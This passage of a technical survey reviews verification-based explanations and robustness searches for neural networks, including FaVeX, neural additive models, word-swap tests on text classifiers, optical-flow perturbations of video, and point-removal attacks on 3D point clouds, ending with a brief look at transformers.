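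An example with nine medical measurements shows the effect. The standard procedure frees features 1 to 5, finds a counterexample for 6, times out on 7, frees 8 and times out on 9. FaVeX also times out on 7 but leaves it free. It then finds counterexamples for 8 and 9, so only 7 remains unknown.

The drawback is that feature 8 is now in the set, although the standard run had proved it safe to free alongside features 1 to 5. The counterexample for feature 8 works only if feature 7 changes too, and feature 7 cannot change once the set is held fixed. The result therefore does not meet the printed definition of a "verifier-optimal" explanation, which requires that the verifier could not prove any further feature safe to add to the invariants. The set is still sufficient, but a "counterfactual" label does not prove that a feature is necessary.

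In exchange, the CIFAR-10 pictures took under two hours instead of seven, and 467 of the 733 fixed pixels came with a counterexample. These are averages over only three pictures, and the network had been trained to be easy to verify.

FaVeX also speeds up the search. After each query, it keeps the altered picture that came closest to changing the label, then looks for the next counterexample by varying only the newly added feature. It stops testing batches once a single feature has failed, because later batches rarely succeed. On a traffic-sign network with 100 ReLU neurons, the average time fell from 477 seconds with batches alone to 30 seconds with FaVeX, and the sets were the same size.

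The table gives some published results. The networks, ranges and computers all differ, so the results can't be ranked against each other, but they give an idea of what is feasible.

| Method | Network | Range | Pixels held fixed | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | Digits, 20 hidden neurons | 0.05 | 181 of 784 | 175 s |
| VeriX+ | Traffic signs, small convolutional | 0.01 | 356 of 1,024 | 251 s |
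| Reduced networks | CIFAR-10, over 4 million weights | 0.001 | 308 of 1,024 | Stopped at 1,000 s |
| FaVeX | Traffic signs, 100 ReLU neurons | 0.1 | 287 of 1,024 | 30 s |
| FaVeX | CIFAR-10, 230,000 ReLU neurons | 0.063 | 733 of 1,024 | 6,533 s |

A set that holds 733 of 1,024 pixels fixed is a valid guarantee, but it explains very little.

### Remembering failed branches

Consecutive queries about one image are nearly identical, but most verifiers start each from scratch. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) record "conflicts", which are combinations of active and inactive neurons that the verifier has already ruled out. A combination that is impossible over one region is also impossible over any smaller region inside it, so a later query on that smaller region can skip it.

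When a batch of pixels fails the test, the program next tries a smaller batch with more pixels held fixed, so the conflicts from the previous query still apply. When a batch succeeds, the next query frees different pixels. Its region is not inside the previous one, so the earlier conflicts may no longer hold.

Reusing conflicts made the feature sets only slightly smaller, with an average of 844 pixels instead of 849 on 70 traffic-sign images. Elsaleh and colleagues started with 1,000 images, but the other 930 produced no conflicts to reuse. The sets are large partly because the free pixels could take any value. Reusing conflicts nearly halved the verification time in a different task, in which the program repeatedly splits a region into smaller ones and can always reuse earlier conflicts.

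### Networks built to be easier to explain

The smallest sufficient set can be found in practice for one type of network, the neural additive model, which gives each input its own small network and adds up their outputs. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2026) uses a verifier to work out how far each small network can lower the total, and ranks the inputs by that amount. The best set of a given size always consists of the highest-ranked inputs, because swapping one of them for a lower-ranked input would let the total fall further.

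In the additive toy classifier with ε = 1, inputs a, b and c can lower the score by 4, 3 and 2 respectively, and the label stays the same if the total drop is at most 3.5. Freeing c allows a drop of 2, but freeing b as well allows a drop of 5. So {a, b} is a smallest sufficient set, though there may be others of the same size. With many inputs, a binary search finds how many to hold fixed. For 1,000 inputs, this takes about ten queries to the whole model. Ranking the inputs takes more queries, but these go only to the small networks and can run in parallel.

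Bassan and colleagues tested this on tables of medical and financial data, not images. On breast cancer records, the average set had 4 features and took 36 seconds to find, compared with 16 features and 637 seconds for the standard procedure using a sensitivity order. On the FICO HELOC credit records, the average set was also smaller than the standard procedure's (5.6 features against 9.5) but took longer to find (318 seconds against 250).

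They also replaced the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced samples of each input. This took seconds, but only 31 per cent of the resulting sets were sufficient on one financial dataset and 25 per cent on the other. Sampling missed values that could change the decision, even though these models are about as simple as neural networks get and only one input had to be sampled at a time.

### The resemblance to the competitive game

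The procedure resembles DeepGame's competitive game, because in both, one side restricts where changes are allowed and the other looks for the most damaging change. Let r(F) be the distance to the nearest counterexample when only the features in F may change. Feature robustness in its simpler sense is the largest r(F) over single features, and a set S is sufficient when r(everything outside S) exceeds ε.

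A result from the game supplies a sufficient set of features. In the picture of the cat, changing the label through the grass alone takes at least five pixels, so if the sky, the trees and the cat are held fixed, the label stays the same when up to four grass pixels change.

That set covers most of the picture, however, because Player I may free only one feature, whereas the verification procedure tries to free as many as it can. The procedure also fixes the distance in advance and searches for a set, while the game fixes the list of features and searches for a distance. In the toy classifier with features {a} and {b, c}, the L∞ radii are 3.5/4 = 0.875 and 3.5/5 = 0.7, so the game favours {a}, although it favours {b, c} in L1. The L∞ radius of {a} also means that holding b and c fixed guarantees the label for any range up to 0.875, which agrees with the earlier table, where {b, c} is sufficient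 at 0.75 but not at 1.

EVA, the saliency method based on verified bounds, also uses proofs, but it uses them to score features separately. Its top-ranked pixels therefore may not form a sufficient set.

### A game played during training

Merlin-Arthur classifiers, which Wäldchen and colleagues proposed in 2022, make the game part of training. The classifier, Arthur, receives only a selected part of each input. One selector, Merlin, picks features that help Arthur give the right label, and another, Morgana, picks features that might lead it to a wrong one. Arthur, which may also decline to answer, is trained to label Merlin's selections correctly and to avoid giving wrong labels on Morgana's.

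If Arthur does well with both Merlin and Morgana on new data, Merlin's features must carry information about the class, because Morgana could exploit a misleading code between Merlin and Arthur. The strength of this conclusion depends on how well Morgana searches and how the features are correlated in the data.

The guarantee is therefore statistical and covers a whole dataset, while a sufficient set comes with a proof about one image. The guarantee also applies only to a classifier trained in this way, so the method cannot explain a decision by a network already in use.

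## Text, video and 3D point clouds

The search game works on any input that a program can divide into features and change in steps. Between 2019 and 2020, researchers at Oxford applied its ideas to text, video and 3D scans, using the following features, moves and distance measures.

| Data | Feature | Move | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | One word | Replace it with another word | L2, between the numbers that represent the words |
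| Video | The motion between two successive frames | Raise or lower a motion value by a fixed step | L2, between the original and altered motion |
| 3D point cloud | One point | Remove it | Number of points removed |

Only the video study uses a two-player game. The text study keeps the tree search, and the 3D study uses a simpler search guided by the network's internal workings.

### Replacing words

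A text classifier first turns each word into a list of numbers, its embedding. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (La Malfa, Wu and colleagues, 2020) defines the safe radius of a text as the distance in embedding space from the text to the nearest point where the classifier's label changes. The paper mostly varies one word at a time, which gives each word its own safe radius, called the per-feature safe radius.

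Monte Carlo tree search finds the upper bounds. Each branch of the tree picks a word to change, and deeper branches change more words. At each new node, the program tries 1,000 replacements from among the word's nearest neighbours and scores the node by the largest drop in the network's confidence. (The average drop worked less well, because hundreds of harmless replacements diluted the effect of a single effective one.) A filter then discards replacements that don't fit the grammar. The bounds may be loose because the score measures the drop in confidence but not how close a replacement is to the original word.

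For lower bounds, La Malfa and colleagues adapt two programs for linear bound propagation: CNN-Cert for convolutional networks and POPQORN for recurrent ones, which read a text word by word and keep a memory of what came before. The program holds all but one word fixed and proves that the label can't change anywhere within some distance of that word in the embedding. If that distance exceeds the embedding's diameter, the largest distance between any two words, no replacement from the vocabulary can change the label. They obtained this guarantee for some film reviews, with small embeddings and a classifier that was about 79 per cent accurate.

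The table gives results for GloVe, an embedding that represents each word as 50 numbers learned from which words occur together. Distances are percentages of the diameter.

| Dataset | Texts that one swap can flip | Words with a successful swap | Average distance of those swaps | Average lower bound, all words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 39.7% | 5.1% | 5.5% | 1.8% |
| AG News | 22.4% | 10.8% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
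| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 81.1% | 37.4% | 5.4% | 0.7% |
| NEWS (short news items) | 96.5% | 34.0% | 5.7% | 0.1% |

La Malfa and colleagues report far larger upper bounds in their main results, at 65 to 95 per cent of the diameter for these four rows. They enter the full diameter for every word where the search found nothing, so their average mostly reflects how often the search failed.

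The number of words that can change the label also depends on how confident the classifier was. The search could flip the label of one AG News item, classified with a confidence of 0.53, by replacing any one of 47 of its 48 words. In another item, classified with a confidence of 0.86, it found no successful swap for any of 42 words. A saliency map of the first item would be bright almost everywhere, so it would be little help in identifying which words mattered.

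La Malfa and colleagues conclude that larger embeddings make classifiers less robust. On SST, the average lower bound fell from 28 per cent of the diameter with 5-dimensional embeddings to 0.2 per cent with 100-dimensional ones. But by their description the proof encloses an L2 ball in a box, which gets looser as dimensions are added, so some of this fall may come from the proof rather than the classifier. They say the tree search confirms the trend, but its published results compare only 50 and 100 dimensions, on the NEWS dataset. There, the share of words with a successful single swap fell from 34 to 29 per cent for GloVe, which suggests the larger embeddings were slightly more robust.

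### Why embedding distance is a doubtful measure of meaning

Words that appear in similar contexts get similar GloVe embeddings, and "good" and "bad" appear in very similar contexts. Suppose "good" lies 0.05 from "bad" and 0.3 from "excellent". A sentiment classifier with a safe radius of 0.1 around "good" must give the same label when "bad" replaces "good". A classifier that correctly changes the label must have a safe radius of less than 0.05, so ranking the two classifiers by robustness would favor the wrong one.

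La Malfa and colleagues accept part of this objection. They consider distance a reasonable guide for embeddings trained along with the classifier, which place words with the same emotional tone close together, but not for high-dimensional GloVe embeddings. They also tried counter-fitting, which adjusts an embedding using known synonyms and antonyms. On AG News, this doubled the average lower bound for 5-dimensional embeddings, though those classifiers were right less than half the time. It made almost no difference for 50-dimensional GloVe embeddings.

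In *The King is Naked*, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) note that almost every point in the embedding space corresponds to no word. A robustness proof must still cover these points, so a counterexample that matches no real text can shrink the certified radius. A large radius also doesn't show that a model is robust to paraphrases, because swapping words one for one can't turn "the movie was good" into "an enjoyable thriller".

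They propose testing "semantic robustness" instead. A linguistic rule, such as negation, generates new texts from an old one, and the classifier passes if its accuracy on them falls by no more than a chosen tolerance. If its normal accuracy is 90 per cent and the tolerance is 5 points, it must get at least 85 per cent of the negated texts right. Negation reverses the correct answer, so a classifier that never changes its label fails. This is a better test of whether a classifier handles language properly, but it doesn't provide a nearest counterexample or the proofs that go with it. La Malfa's work on optimal robust explanations, which used finite lists of similar words, was a compromise between the two approaches.

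### The comparison with LIME

La Malfa and colleagues also turn their lower bounds into saliency maps, in which words with a small bound are bright. They compare these with maps from LIME, a popular method that fits a linear model to the classifier's behaviour near the input and scores each word by its weight in that model.

In a positive film review, their map marked the word "many" and LIME's did not. They then ran the tree search and found that replacing "many" with "worst" changed the label to negative. In a news item about health, their map marked a colon that LIME's did not, but they don't report that replacing the colon changed the label.

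The first case proves that replacing "many" with "worst" can change the label, but not that the classifier relied on "many". "Worst" is strong negative evidence and might have flipped the label from almost any position. Replacing each of the other words with "worst" in turn would have settled this. The evidence about the colon is even less certain, because a small lower bound may only mean that the proof was weak there.

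The two examples also don't show that LIME was wrong, because a word can contribute little to a positive label even if replacing it with a negative word would weaken the prediction. La Malfa and colleagues argue that their method, unlike a linear model, can handle curved decision boundaries, but they don't score either method on a set of texts.

### Changing the motion in a video

*Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (Wu and Kwiatkowska, 2019) extends the cooperative game to video. The features are optical flows, which record how far and in which direction each pixel appears to move between consecutive frames, so a five-frame video has four flows. Player I picks a flow, Player II changes values inside it, and the program alters the frames to match.

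The tested network uses VGG16 to process each frame and a recurrent network to process the results in order. It recognises human actions in UCF101, a collection of 13,320 clips in 101 classes, using one frame per second. Its test accuracy is 99.7 per cent. In one example, a barely visible change to the optical flow switched the network's classification from "long jump", at 100 per cent confidence, to "floor gymnastics", at 86 per cent.

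Upper bounds come from a gradient search. To estimate the gradient, the program changes each of a frame's 50,176 pixels in turn, which takes about 30 minutes per frame. Lower bounds come from A*. Wu and Kwiatkowska give both bounds for two clips, in L2:

| Clip | Lower bound | Upper bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer throw | 52.95 after 1,000 rounds | 5,670.31 after 20 rounds | 107 |
| Floor gymnastics | 146.61 after 1,500 rounds | 2,100.45 after 20 rounds | 14 |

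The lower bounds rose and the upper bounds fell, which is described as convergence, but the two were still far apart when the searches stopped. As with images, A* slowed as the search tree grew, and the lower bound converged faster when the players could change less of the input.

Wu and Kwiatkowska call every change smaller than the lower bound "absolutely safe". This is hard to accept, because a single flow has more than a billion possible pairs of positions, and 1,000 rounds of A* can't check them all. Either the step was so large that one or two moves covered the whole distance, or the search could change only a small part of each flow. The proof also needs a link between distances in the flow and distances in the frames, which Wu and Kwiatkowska leave open because it depends on how the flow is computed.

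Another drawback of flow as a measure of change is that brightening a frame hardly affects it, because nothing has moved. The network receives the frames, so a change of brightness could fool it while the flow distance stayed close to zero. Wu and Kwiatkowska see flow's insensitivity to such changes as a strength. They test brightness separately, using distances between frames, and report a lower bound of 548.68 for the hammer throw. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of one frame, that is 1.4 units per value, which nobody would notice if pixel values run from 0 to 255.

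The study doesn't produce a saliency map, but computing a safe radius for each flow would give one that shows which moments of the clip are most fragile. That map could easily miss evidence that doesn't move, such as the colour of the pool, which a network might use to recognise front crawl.

### Removing points from a 3D scan

A laser scanner records an object as a point cloud, a set of positions in space. In *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting*, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2019) look for the fewest points whose removal changes the label a network gives the object. They mainly target PointNet, a network whose design makes it unusually easy to see which points can affect the decision.

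PointNet turns each point into 1,024 numbers. It then takes the largest value in each of the 1,024 places, and the rest of the network receives only this summary. Suppose there are three points with two numbers each: (5, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 3). The summary is (5, 4). Removing the third point does not change the summary, so that point is not critical. Removing the first changes the summary to (3, 4), so the first point is critical. The third point now supplies the 3, so it has become critical.

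The attack computes the critical set, ranks its points by saliency and removes them one at a time, skipping any whose removal would raise confidence in the correct label. Once the label changes, it puts back every point it didn't need to remove. If there is time, it repeats the process in a different order.

Removing 32 of 2,048 points (1.6 per cent) made PointNet classify a man in a winter coat as a plant. Removing 26 points from a car changed its classification to sofa. Wicker and Kwiatkowska also attacked VoxNet, which divides space into small cubes, and tested each network on 200 objects. The table shows accuracy on ModelNet40, a standard set of 3D shapes in 40 classes, and on objects from KITTI, which contains laser scans from a self-driving car.

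| Network and data | Nothing removed | 25% removed at random | 25% removed by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet, ModelNet40 | 82.5% | 79.4% | 17.9% |
| PointNet, KITTI | 73.0% | 72.5% | 49.5% |
| VoxNet, ModelNet40 | 76.1% | 60.9% | 0% |
| VoxNet, KITTI | 71.5% | 55.5% | 0% |

On ModelNet40, VoxNet's accuracy reached zero after the attack removed only 6.5 per cent of the input. Random removal had made both networks look much safer than they are. PointNet's critical set typically has 450 to 500 points, so a randomly chosen point has only about a one in four chance of mattering. The small size of this set protects the network from random losses, but an attacker can target the points in it. Neither test imitates a real obstruction, which would hide neighbouring points together.

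Wicker and Kwiatkowska claim that their attack finds the smallest possible removal if it tries every order. It could not try them all in practice, because 450 critical points can be removed in about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ orders and the attack had two to five seconds per object. Even with unlimited time, it can miss the smallest removal. If removing either of two points alone raises the confidence but removing both changes the label, the attack may never remove the first point. The reported numbers are therefore upper bounds on the size of the smallest removal.

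The critical set is a sufficient explanation of the label when points are only removed. As long as all the critical points stay, removing any of the others leaves the summary, and therefore the label, unchanged. This follows from the network's design, so proving it doesn't require a verifier. Exact ties are an exception, because two points that share a maximum both count as non-critical. The guarantee doesn't cover added or moved points, which could exceed the current maximum.

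But the critical set is a poor guide to which points matter most. It contains about a quarter of the object's points, yet removing about 30 can be enough to change the network's answer. It also leaves out points that become critical only after others have been removed, which is why PointNet kept some accuracy after losing a quarter of its points. The idea hardly applies to VoxNet, since every occupied cube has some influence, and Wicker and Kwiatkowska simply call the top 25 per cent critical.

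### Transformers and language models

La Malfa and colleagues left transformers, the type of network behind current language models, for future work. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used the two-player game, or a tree search over input features, to test or explain a transformer.

According to *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021), most earlier attacks on text models proposed changes to words or characters and chose among them greedily or with beam search, which keeps only a few of the best candidates at each step. The paper's gradient-based attack cut one transformer's accuracy from 94.2 to 2.5 per cent. In *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021) used local search to choose word replacements for attacks on 26 language-processing models. Their method usually needed about a tenth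 as many queries as other methods, and they proved a limit on how far its result could fall short of the best possible one.

Tree search is common in work on language models, but it explores the model's outputs rather than its inputs. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) divides these applications into finding better answers and generating training data. *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to explain a tree search's decisions.

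*Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* (Tabei, 2026) describes the recent method closest to the game. It uses Monte Carlo tree search to find changes that would reverse a decision such as a rejected loan. A language model proposes several edits at each node, and the classifier checks every one. The system under test is the classifier, which works on tabular data, and the language model only helps with the search. Tabei also looks for many distinct counterexamples instead of the nearest one. With 30 calls to the language model, the search returned more of them than three older methods on four datasets. However, the methods did not have equal budgets, and one of the older ones, DiCE, changed fewer features and took less time.

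Most robustness tests for language models apply a fixed list of changes. *Brittlebench* (2026) measures how performance shifts when prompts change in ways that should preserve their meaning, such as extra spaces or quotation marks. *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?* (2025) is closer to a per-feature test because it divides a prompt into parts, such as the role, the instruction and the examples, and alters or deletes each part separately. Selecting a part corresponds to Player I's choice of feature, but the method then applies preset changes, whereas Player II would search for the most damaging one.

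Another approach is to ask the model for its own counterexample. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), a model labels a text, rewrites it with as few changes as possible so that the label should change, and then labels the new version. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) reports that, across seven models, such rewrites produced the intended answer 35 to 96 per cent of the time on yes-or-no decision scenarios and 11 to 100 per cent of the time on questions built from census data. Even a successful rewrite may be far from the nearest counterexample.

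The amount of computation is one likely reason nobody has tried the full search. With 1,000 trial replacements per word, the first level of La Malfa and colleagues' tree takes 50,000 runs of the network for a 50-word text and a million for a 1,000-word prompt. The game also needs a clear test for whether the decision has changed. For a classifier, you can check whether the label changed, but a language model can word the same answer in many ways.
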